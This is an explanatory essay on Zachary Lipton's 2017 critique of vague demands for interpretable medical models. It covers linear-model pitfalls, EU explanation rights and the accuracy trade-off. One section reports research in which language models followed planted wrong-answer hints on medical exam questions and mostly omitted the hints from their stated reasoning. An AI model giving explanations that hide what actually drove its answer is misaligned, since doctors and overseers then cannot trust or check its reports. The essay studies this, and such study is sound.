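# Zachary Lipton's "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!" and the demand for interpretable models in medicine

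## What the paper says and where it came from

Machine learning means fitting computer models to data so that they can make predictions. Researchers use "interpretability" for several properties that are supposed to let people understand a model or its predictions, though they dispute what the term means. By 2017 many researchers were designing interpretable models, and they often justified this by saying that doctors would not act on a prediction nobody could explain. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked for Amazon, thought this claim was too vague to base a field on.

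*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) begins with a fictional speech by a researcher who works with doctors. The doctors want to predict which patients will die, recognise cancer in scans and spot diagnoses in electronic health records. The researcher can train a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, and it can even give the right answer. But a doctor won't accept a cancer diagnosis just because it came from the network. The doctor wants to know why, so the speaker concludes that doctors need interpretable models. Lipton signs the speech "Prototypical call to arms" and says that he hears refrains like it in technical, industrial and political circles.

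Lipton calls the discomfort behind such speeches well founded and wants people to be careful about putting machine learning, or anything else, where it could do serious social harm. But he complains that "the doctor just won't accept that" gives researchers nothing definite to work on. They first have to establish what exactly the stakeholders won't accept, what they want instead, and whether what they want is reasonable and feasible. The stakeholders are the people a model affects or serves, who in medicine are mainly doctors, patients and regulators.

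Talking to doctors would begin to answer the first two questions. Whether a want is reasonable is a matter of judgment, and whether it is feasible depends on the technology. Lipton takes his example of an infeasible want from lending. People might insist that whatever decides on their loan must understand what a loan is and what it means to pay one off. A model that has only learned to predict repayment from past records has no such understanding, and adding an explanation afterwards could not supply it. A researcher who offered these people an explanation method would be solving the wrong problem, because they would need a different kind of system.

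### The symposium

Lipton posted the paper on 20 November 2017 and revised it four days later. He wrote it for a symposium on interpretable machine learning, held on 7 December in Long Beach, California, as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences. The organisers had invited arguments for or against interpretability as well as new techniques. Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list 25 papers in the proceedings. Most present techniques, such as ways to visualise a network, score its inputs or build a classifier that is "interpretable by design", and Lipton's is one of the few about the idea of interpretability itself.

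The official description of the event, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treats the need for interpretability as fairly obvious. Its example is the self-driving car, where engineers have to understand rare but serious mistakes and a plain black-box model "will not suffice". But the speakers in NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that it does not, according to *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Lipton was not in that debate, but he joined four other researchers on a panel that Caruana moderated, NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017).

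### The basic terms, and a model that got asthma wrong

Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, is also the source of the medical case that people in this field often cite. He and his colleagues described a model that predicts a pneumonia patient's probability of death. It is an example of supervised learning, in which developers train a model on past patients whose outcomes they know so that it can predict outcomes for new ones.

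The simplest version to picture is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score:

score = (w₁ × age) + (w₂ × temperature) + (w₃ × asthma)

Here "asthma" is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. Training sets the weights. If w₃ comes out negative, the model gives every asthmatic a lower risk of death than an otherwise identical patient without asthma, and anyone who reads the weights can see this. Lipton questions how reliable such readings are. In a large neural network, the same pattern could be spread over thousands of parameters, with no single number to look up. Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

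The pneumonia model assigned asthmatics a lower risk. Lipton (2016), retelling the case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, explains that asthmatics with pneumonia really had died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, staff would treat asthmatics less aggressively, and the low risk would no longer hold. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, since the asthmatics in those records had received the extra care too. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, concludes that black-box models can be dangerous in medicine despite their high accuracy, because people cannot yet understand them.

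### What Lipton had argued before

Lipton had built medical models of the kind his invented speaker describes. In *Phenotyping of Clinical Time Series with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2015) trained networks to classify diagnoses from measurements taken over time in a pediatric intensive care unit. The records were irregular and had many missing values. Lipton identifies another difficulty with such work, deciding what a model should optimise, in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Temporally-Structured Human Activities Data*.

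That problem is at the centre of *Mythos*, which he presented at a workshop in 2016 and later expanded. The 2017 paper depends heavily on it. Lipton reasons that if people want an interpretation as well as a prediction, the number the model was built to improve must leave out something they care about. Developers usually train a model to minimise error and judge it by a score such as accuracy, but often no score captures the real goal. An employer using a hiring algorithm, for example, wants productive staff but also wants to act ethically and legally, and nobody knows how to express ethics as a quantity to maximise. In the pneumonia case, the developers aimed to predict deaths in the records, but a hospital would want to prevent deaths.

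The original version of *Mythos* then groups what people hope to get from interpretability into four aims, and the expanded version adds fairness as a fifth.

Lipton first considers trust, which he says can mean at least three things. It can mean confidence that the model will predict well, in which case a good enough test record should be enough and interpretability "would serve no purpose". It can mean feeling at ease with a model because one understands it, whether or not that understanding is useful. Or it can mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal in real conditions, when these differ from the goal and conditions in training. A doctor who rejects the network's cancer diagnosis might lack any of the three. More test results would satisfy a doctor who lacks the first kind of trust but would help much less with the other two, so it matters that we can't tell from the invented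 speech which kind is missing.

Causality is the hope of learning something about the world from a model. A model may find a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but supervised learning finds only associations, and an unobserved third factor could cause both. Scientists can treat the association as a hypothesis and test it. Transferability is the hope that a model will still work when conditions change, including when its own use changes them, as would happen with the asthmatics.

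Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and the model only assists. A diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases may be useful even if the doctor learns nothing about how it works. People also want to check that automated decisions are fair and meet ethical standards, but Lipton notes that they struggle to define what would meet those standards. He adds that researchers had written little about contestability, the chance to challenge a decision.

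The other half of *Mythos* is about means, and its main division is between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is understanding how the model works, and Lipton separates three kinds:

- Simulatability: a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Most people could manage a linear model with 20 parameters. Few could hold a thousand in mind.
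- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, even if they do not understand the model that comes out of it. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. For deep neural networks nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

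A post-hoc explanation accounts for a prediction after the model has made it, and need not show how the model works. It might be a sentence in plain English or a set of earlier tumours that resemble the one in question. For images it is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. A program typically makes the map by calculating, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly (the gradient of the output with respect to the input), and displaying the results as an image. Researchers can explain a black box this way without altering it or losing accuracy, but they have no guarantee that the explanation matches the process that produced the prediction.

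### The argument of the 2017 paper

Lipton had already published these distinctions, so he could be brief. He discusses the people who build interpretable models, those who dismiss that work, and the stakeholders in whose name the builders work.

Lipton argues that people who build interpretable models use the word "interpretable" to mean many things. Some call a model interpretable because it is simple. Others want every parameter to have an intuitive meaning, or want the output to move in only one direction as an input rises, and others attach post-hoc explanations to models of any kind. Many papers never define the term, and he complains that sometimes the only proof is an attractive picture. He writes that "technical solutions have arrived ahead of technical questions," since builders don't ask what the interpretability is for or whether any supervised learning model could provide it.

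Those who dismiss the demand for interpretability ask why machines should have to explain their decisions when people cannot really explain their own. Lipton rejects this argument as contrary to common sense, though he grants that human explanations are often incomplete and sometimes dishonest. He thinks both sides of the debate make the mistake of arguing about interpretability without defining it.

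The part about stakeholders is the most original, since *Mythos* has little on it. Researchers say they work on interpretability because stakeholders demand it, yet "few have bothered to ask what precisely they do want". This does no harm where the task is already agreed, as when an engineer builds a program to sort a grower's ripe fruit from unripe without learning the produce business. Interpretability has no agreed task, so working in isolation does harm. Lipton's example is the European Union's data protection law, which contains a provision that many people call a right to explanation. Legal scholars were still disputing what the provision means and whether it creates such a right. Machine learning researchers mentioned it in passing in their papers, and they knew it only through a single article written for a machine learning audience.

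For contrast, Lipton points to NYU School of Law's April 2017 conference *Algorithms and Explanations*, where policy experts and machine learning scientists met people from medicine, journalism, policing and lending.

Lipton blames incentives for his own field's failure to do the same. Researchers make careers out of technical work, and the technical conferences seldom published position papers. A researcher could therefore publish an algorithm and call it interpretable, but would have trouble publishing an article on whether such claims have any foundation. Lipton's record fits this account, since both of his papers appeared at side events rather than in a main programme.

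The conferences have since opened tracks for papers like Lipton's. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) started one for position papers in 2024, chaired by Kiri Wagstaff, who had sat on the 2017 panel with Lipton. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) asked for arguments on topics including research priorities and trends in the field's scholarship. ICML expected to accept about the same share of papers there as in the main track. NeurIPS followed a year later, as Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) announced in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. The other half of Lipton's explanation has held up better. NeurIPS (2026) reported that in the track's first year the organisers had turned away many submissions without review because they amounted to "our method is superior and the community should adopt or investigate it".

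### What the paper leaves out

Lipton reports no experiments or data. He faults his colleagues for not asking doctors what they want, but he doesn't ask any himself or survey the literature to show how few researchers have. When he compares his field with the policy world, he acknowledges relying on "subjective experience". The lack of evidence is forgivable in a short paper meant to pose a question, but the paper doesn't show whether real doctors behave like the one in the speech.

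The paper also doesn't develop an argument about accuracy, although readers who know Lipton's other work might expect one. *Mythos* briefly warns that transparent models might win doctors' trust at the expense of better health care. In a 2015 KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, written when he was a doctoral student, Lipton observed that people sometimes use doctors' understandable reluctance to defer to machines as grounds for excluding powerful models. He ended the post with four questions: why people want interpretability, which notion of it applies, which techniques might provide it, and what people are willing to sacrifice for it. The 2017 paper also poses four questions, but none corresponds to the last of these.

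## Why "interpretable" has to be defined before it can be supplied

A hospital that asked for an interpretable model in 2017 could have received a simple model, one with meaningful parameters, one whose output only rises or only falls with each input, or a neural network with post-hoc explanations. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model with only three parameters might apply them to inputs no doctor recognises, and a model whose output always rises with each of its thousand inputs might be too big for anyone to follow.

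Lipton asks whether a linear model, which people often treat as the standard interpretable model, is interpretable. He answers yes if the word means simple, and maybe if it means giving verbal explanations, since a post-hoc technique could supply them. If it means explaining what the predictions depend on in the real world, he answers "decidedly not". He thinks the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker.

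A linear model also passes the test about rising and falling, because a positive weight on age means that the score goes up with every extra year. Each weight belongs to one input, so the parameters seem to have meanings. But Lipton had already argued in *Mythos* that a linear model passes some of these tests only under certain conditions. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simple. Its weights mean little if the inputs mean little, and developers often have to combine and transform the raw measurements heavily before a linear model performs about as well as a neural network. The network usually takes the measurements with little change, so its inputs may make more sense to a doctor. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree.

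### A readable weight that misleads

A weight can also be easy to read and still mislead. In the 2017 paper, Lipton remarks that this way of reading linear models "may be specious" but defers the criticism, which he had already made in *Mythos*. There he gives the example of a model that may associate vaccination with more flu or with less, depending on whether its inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The invented figures below show how that can happen.

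| Group (invented figures) | People | Flu cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All vaccinated | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |
| All unvaccinated | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

Within each age group, vaccinated people catch flu half as often. Overall they catch it more often, because most of them are old and old people in this example are much more likely to catch flu. Suppose a developer fits a linear model to these records by least squares, the usual method, which picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With vaccination as the only input, the result in percentage points is:

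risk = 5.6 + (2.6 × vaccinated)

If the developer adds age as an input, it becomes:

risk = 2.9 − (5.5 × vaccinated) + (13.5 × old)

The weight on vaccination has changed sign, but the second model is still crude. It gives vaccinated young people a risk slightly below zero. Its vaccination weight of 5.5 points is also wrong for both age groups, because it is halfway between the 10-point difference in rates among the old and the 1-point difference among the young.

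A doctor who saw only the first model might conclude that the vaccine causes flu and stop giving it. But if the vaccine in fact halves the risk at each age, the 1,000 vaccinated people would have had 164 cases without it instead of 82. The doctor would have read the weight correctly, since vaccinated people in this population are more likely to get flu, and the model would keep predicting this accurately for new people from the same population. The mistake is to treat the weight as a forecast of what would happen if somebody changed a patient's vaccination status. Even with age added to the model, the doctor would still have to know that no other missing input, such as immune deficiency, would change the weight again, and the model can't show that.

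A neural network trained on the same records would have the same problem. This is why Lipton complains that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all supervised learning shares. He points out that linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones and do not account for what people consider fair.

Being able to see a model's weights is a real advantage. A doctor who sees a positive weight on vaccination may get suspicious and ask about age, much as people caught the asthma error in the pneumonia model, whereas the same pattern could go unnoticed in a large network. But that suspicion comes from what the doctor already knows about vaccines, and the doctor would probably miss a wrong weight that looked plausible.

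### Three requests from a doctor

Lipton's four questions are easier to apply to particular requests than to "interpretability". Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has a high risk of death, and the doctor won't accept the number alone. The doctor might want any of three things instead.

She might ask which inputs moved this score, perhaps to make sure that the model isn't reacting to a mistyped lab result. That is reasonable, and also feasible. For a linear model, a program can compare the patient with an average one, input by input:

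contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

For a neural network, the answer can come from the same calculation that produces a saliency map. Lipton warns that this answer holds only close to the case in question, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Still, the request is specific enough for researchers to work on.

The doctor might reasonably ask which treatment would lower a patient's risk, but a model that has only learned to predict can't tell her. The first flu model, for example, would give a vaccinated patient a lower score if the vaccination were removed from the record, but that doesn't show that skipping the vaccine would lower the patient's risk. She needs causal evidence, which could come from a randomised trial or from an analysis of existing records, though Lipton notes that such analyses usually rely on strong assumptions. He also considers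 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Such a system can learn what its actions cause, but only by experimenting, which in a hospital would mean experimenting on patients.

Or the doctor might ask whether the system understands what cancer is. Lipton's conclusion about his loan example applies here too: "no conceivable interpretation technique" could salvage a model that has no understanding to reveal. A hospital could attach a language model to its cancer classifier and have it write paragraphs about tumours, but the knowledge in them would come from the language model, not the classifier. In *Mythos*, Lipton discusses an early design of this type, in which one model acts and another explains the strategy in words. He cautions that these explanations may sound plausible without accurately describing the first model's decisions. It is less clear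 whether the doctor's request is reasonable, since doctors already rely on blood tests that understand nothing. She may really want some assurance that the model won't make mistakes that a person with medical knowledge would avoid, which researchers could at least test for.

All three requests fit the line in Lipton's invented speech about wanting to know why the network gives the output it does. A researcher who heard only the "why" might build the same saliency map for each, but the map would help only with the request about inputs.

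### The right to explanation

European law has created a real demand of this kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lipton's colleagues knew the law only through an article by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman. Other scholars, including Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that the law contained no right to explanation. Anyone who offered an algorithm to satisfy this right was therefore trying to meet a requirement that was still in dispute.

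In *Mythos*, Lipton had suggested that, because decisions were also meant to be contestable under the law, a useful explanation should present clear reasoning made up of falsifiable claims. It should also give people a natural way to dispute those claims and get the decision changed if the claims are wrong. He left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

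The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, settled part of the argument and shows why Lipton worried about that. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The company explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the company sent her, including a score, contradicted the decision by indicating very good credit.

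The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result, because people have to understand a decision before they can contest it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complicated the calculation, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. The judges suggested that in a case like hers, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The decision also binds other national courts that face a similar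 issue, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The Court of Justice even had to interpret the word "meaningful." It noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated all of these meanings as complementary.

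By Lipton's test, the ruling does well on contestability and less well on falsifiability. A statement like "with €300 more income a month you would have passed" (an invented example) is falsifiable because someone could change the figure and run the model again, but the customer can't run it. The Austrian court's expert had proposed giving her a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held instead that a company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

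The judges' suggestion also suits credit better than medicine. Under the first flu model, a vaccinated patient could be given the kind of explanation they describe, that without the vaccination the patient's predicted risk would have been 5.6% instead of 8.2%. This is short, clear and true of the model. Someone disputing a decision could use it, but a patient who took it as medical advice might come to harm.

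### What the law leaves open in medicine

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) finds that EU law still does not specify what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The GDPR's safeguards apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so most clinical systems fall outside them because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar notes that the human oversight meant to protect patients may, paradoxically, weaken their claim to an explanation.

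The EU's newer AI Act has its own right to explanation. The text as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in *Annex III*. The health-related uses on that list are eligibility for public healthcare, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls and triage, but not diagnosis. In its examples, the Commission includes systems that prioritise emergency-department patients only if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that medical devices come under a separate list of regulated products, Annex I. A network that reads scans for cancer, the case in Lipton's speech, would therefore normally fall outside Article 86, although Ankolekar reads the Act as giving patients a legal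 basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply even to the systems on the list. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. When the delay was still a proposal, the Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explained that Article 86 might apply in the meantime but would have no practical effect, since no system would yet count as high-risk.

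Ankolekar makes a more definite proposal, that an explanation for patients could cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its known limitations, and the alternatives. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer questions on these points after the appointment. Doctors might want something else, but this proposal has a stated purpose and a test it could fail, which makes it much closer to what Lipton was asking for than the word "meaningful" is.

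### Does a field need the definition first?

One might reply that Lipton has the order backwards, and that researchers may have to build many supposedly interpretable models before anyone can say what the word should mean. Biologists learned much about living things without agreeing on a definition of life, and people built useful thermometers long before physicists understood what temperature was.

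Lipton's contrast with fruit sorting suggests that a field can do without a definition if it has an accepted way to tell success from failure. The engineers who build a fruit sorter need no theory of ripeness, because they and the growers agree on what counts as a mistake and can count the mistakes. Early thermometer makers could likewise check whether two instruments agreed. In 2017, interpretability often had neither a definition nor an accepted test of success.

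"Interpretable" still has no agreed definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a surge in interpretable models without agreement on what the term means, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews in which seven participants thought "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable, others clearly distinguished them, and most wanted common definitions.

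Many definitions of "interpretable" have been proposed. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* counts a model as interpretable if its user, reasoning from the same inputs, reaches the same results, though checking this directly is computationally intractable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability by how well a user can compute, approximate or describe the model. The first flu model would seem to meet both definitions, since anyone can add 5.6 and 2.6, but it would still mislead the doctor just as badly. A hospital couldn't tell from a general definition, even one that everybody accepted, whether a model was fit for a given use.

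The objection therefore works against Lipton's broader warning that the field might fail to mature without firmer foundations, because researchers have plainly kept producing methods. It is much weaker against what he asks of an individual paper, because a researcher can do that without waiting for the rest of the field to agree on a definition. In *Mythos*, he wants anyone who claims interpretability to say which sense they mean. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

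## Human explanations, and whether accuracy should come first

Lipton calls researchers who dismiss the demand for interpretability "detractors." They see little sense in asking more of a model than of the doctor whose work it takes over, since society trusts doctors even though nobody can inspect how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis.

Lipton replies with an example from the symposium he was writing for. Every speaker there could explain why they had submitted a paper and describe the chain of events they expected to lead to a trip to California. People can do this because they know a lot about how society and the physical world work. He adds that the detractors don't live by their own argument, since it would be hard to find one who never asks others for reasons. He grants that people are not transparent and would fail other common tests for an interpretable model, such as having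 few parameters.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Lipton's remark in *Mythos* that, for all we know, people may make their decisions by one process and explain them by another. He also gave an example of misleading explanations, in which universities credit applicants with "leadership" or "originality" in decisions that often disguise racial or gender discrimination. If the two processes are separate, the speakers at the symposium might also have made up their reasons afterwards. Everyone asks for reasons because people find the answers useful, but that doesn't show the answers are accurate.

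The two positions are compatible if an explanation can be useful without accurately reporting someone's thinking. Suppose a doctor says that she suspects pneumonia because the patient has a fever and a crackling sound in one lung. Perhaps she really recognised it from the way he looked when he walked in. A colleague can still listen to the lung and order an X-ray. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, would call her explanation a justification, meaning an account of why a judgment is good rather than of how she reached it. They complain that researchers in explainable AI rarely separate the two. Lipton's remark in *Mythos* casts doubt on her explanation as a report of her thinking, but doesn't weaken it as a justification.

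Lipton's example is an easy one, though, because people plan a conference trip and so have their reasons before they act. Much diagnosis is closer to recognising a face. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes it as a perceptual skill that clinicians build up over years and use without working through inferences. A radiologist may struggle to say what made a shadow look like cancer, and her hospital trusts her mainly because of her training and record. For diagnoses like these, the detractors' comparison seems fair.

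Grote also reports an objection to the comparison from Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that technical systems malfunction because somebody made a poor design choice, so people need to be able to examine the technical details. That is a good reason to ask more of a model than of a doctor. But it is mainly a reason for engineers to want transparency, and we can infer little from it about what the doctor needs.

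### Language models and the reasons they give

The supervised learning models Lipton had in mind could output a diagnosis but not the reasons for it. A language model can also cite the symptoms, name a mechanism and rule out alternatives, drawing on a great deal of medical knowledge. This is roughly how Lipton said people, unlike linear models, explain their decisions. His doubt about people's explanations therefore applies to language models too, since the reasons they state may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when the stated reasons did produce the answer.

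Researchers can test this with a model, though not with a doctor, by presenting the same case again with one thing changed. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), using three models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and for each step it quoted the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

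That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because an exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model could rely on all of them and still answer correctly when one is removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and the removals lowered its overall accuracy by two points.

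Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question that gave a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without the hint, all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly, so the hint almost certainly caused most of these wrong answers. Yet ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it only about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have the same effect, although the researchers tested only explicit hints.

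Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six other models and 150 questions. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% for questions the models had answered correctly and 40% for the rest. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them later. A less alarming interpretation is that unsure models change their answers more readily whatever is removed, and the researchers did find more changes on questions where a model's answers varied from run to run. They caution that the test measures behaviour and does not reveal a model's inner workings.

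How much the written reasons matter may also depend on the task. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes problems that a model can't solve without writing out its steps from simpler ones, such as spotting an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, where the explanation may be only a learned habit. If so, doctors would get the least dependable explanations in routine cases, and they couldn't tell this from reading them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, so a checklist of what the explanation contains won't detect this.

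Language models, much like people, can thus give a doctor reasons that the doctor can check, but their accounts of how they reached their answers are unreliable. The reasons are most useful to readers who know enough to check them. When Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to patients' questions, the physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

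### The case for putting accuracy first

If neither people nor models can be relied on to report how they decide, a hospital might do better to choose by results. Lipton leaned toward this view in 2016, when he warned that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might mean giving up better care. He observed that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. He wrote that before sacrificing predictive power, researchers should make sure the wish for transparency isn't "simply a concession to institutional biases against new methods".

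The philosopher Alex John London developed the point in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. They were right to, because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London adds that relying on a plausible explanation can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. He therefore wants hospitals to treat a model much as they treat a drug, testing it against the alternatives for a specific task and using it only for that task. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for their lower accuracy.

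Grote thinks the analogy with drugs fails after the trial. Doctors can often expect a drug to work outside the trial if the participants resembled their own patients, but a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or the labelling differ. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. London asks hospitals to keep auditing models after they start using them, which would catch some of these failures, but only after they had begun.

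### What the test score hid in the pneumonia case

The asthma error is the best-known example used to argue against relying on test results. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how it came to light. In the mid-1990s, a project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a linear model whose score is converted into a probability, scored 0.77.

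The project used logistic regression anyway. A third method, which produced readable rules, had made the asthma error because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they decided against the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had made the asthma error too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

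Correcting the error would probably have lowered a model's AUC on the project's own records, because asthmatics in those records really had died less often. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care. It goes wrong only if a hospital uses it to predict who would die without that care, and he would have hospitals test each model on the decision it will support. He is right, but a trial of that decision would have meant sending some asthmatics home with pneumonia, and the harm to them would have revealed the error. Because somebody could read the rule, the researchers found the problem before any patient was at risk.

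People can still miss the flaws in a model they can read. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from the same project, they found that it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the cause is again earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had missed both problems, even though it had readable models of its own.

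### How much accuracy is at stake

The new model also casts doubt on the trade-off that London and Lipton worry about. Caruana and colleagues replaced the fixed weights of a linear model with curves:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + ...

Each f is a graph showing how much a given value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk, and doctors can redraw or delete a graph they think is wrong. The model also contains ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which people can view as heat maps. The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. Caruana later said that it was as accurate as the best of the neural networks from the 1990s. But in the abstract of a later talk,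 *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he writes that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements and have been properly prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when her team could see what a model was doing, noticed faults in the data and corrected them.

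Other evidence supports her view for this kind of data. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) cites, found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression in clinical prediction. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched black boxes on two general datasets and fell slightly short of the best ones on a third. Her view is harder to support for images. Rudin believes that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but Grote notes that practically all the recent breakthroughs in medicine came from deep learning, and he doubts that very simple models are feasible there. He has more hope for networks with some readable parts, such as one that compares mammograms with earlier cases. So the loss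 of accuracy may be small for a model that predicts deaths from hospital records and larger for one that looks for cancer in scans, both of which the doctor in Lipton's invented speech wants.

Rudin argues that keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation does not avoid the choice. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could simply replace it. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a doctor cannot tell which ones.

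### What doctors will use

Hatherley and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to London. They accept for the sake of argument that interpretable models are less accurate, but still think hospitals may do better with them.

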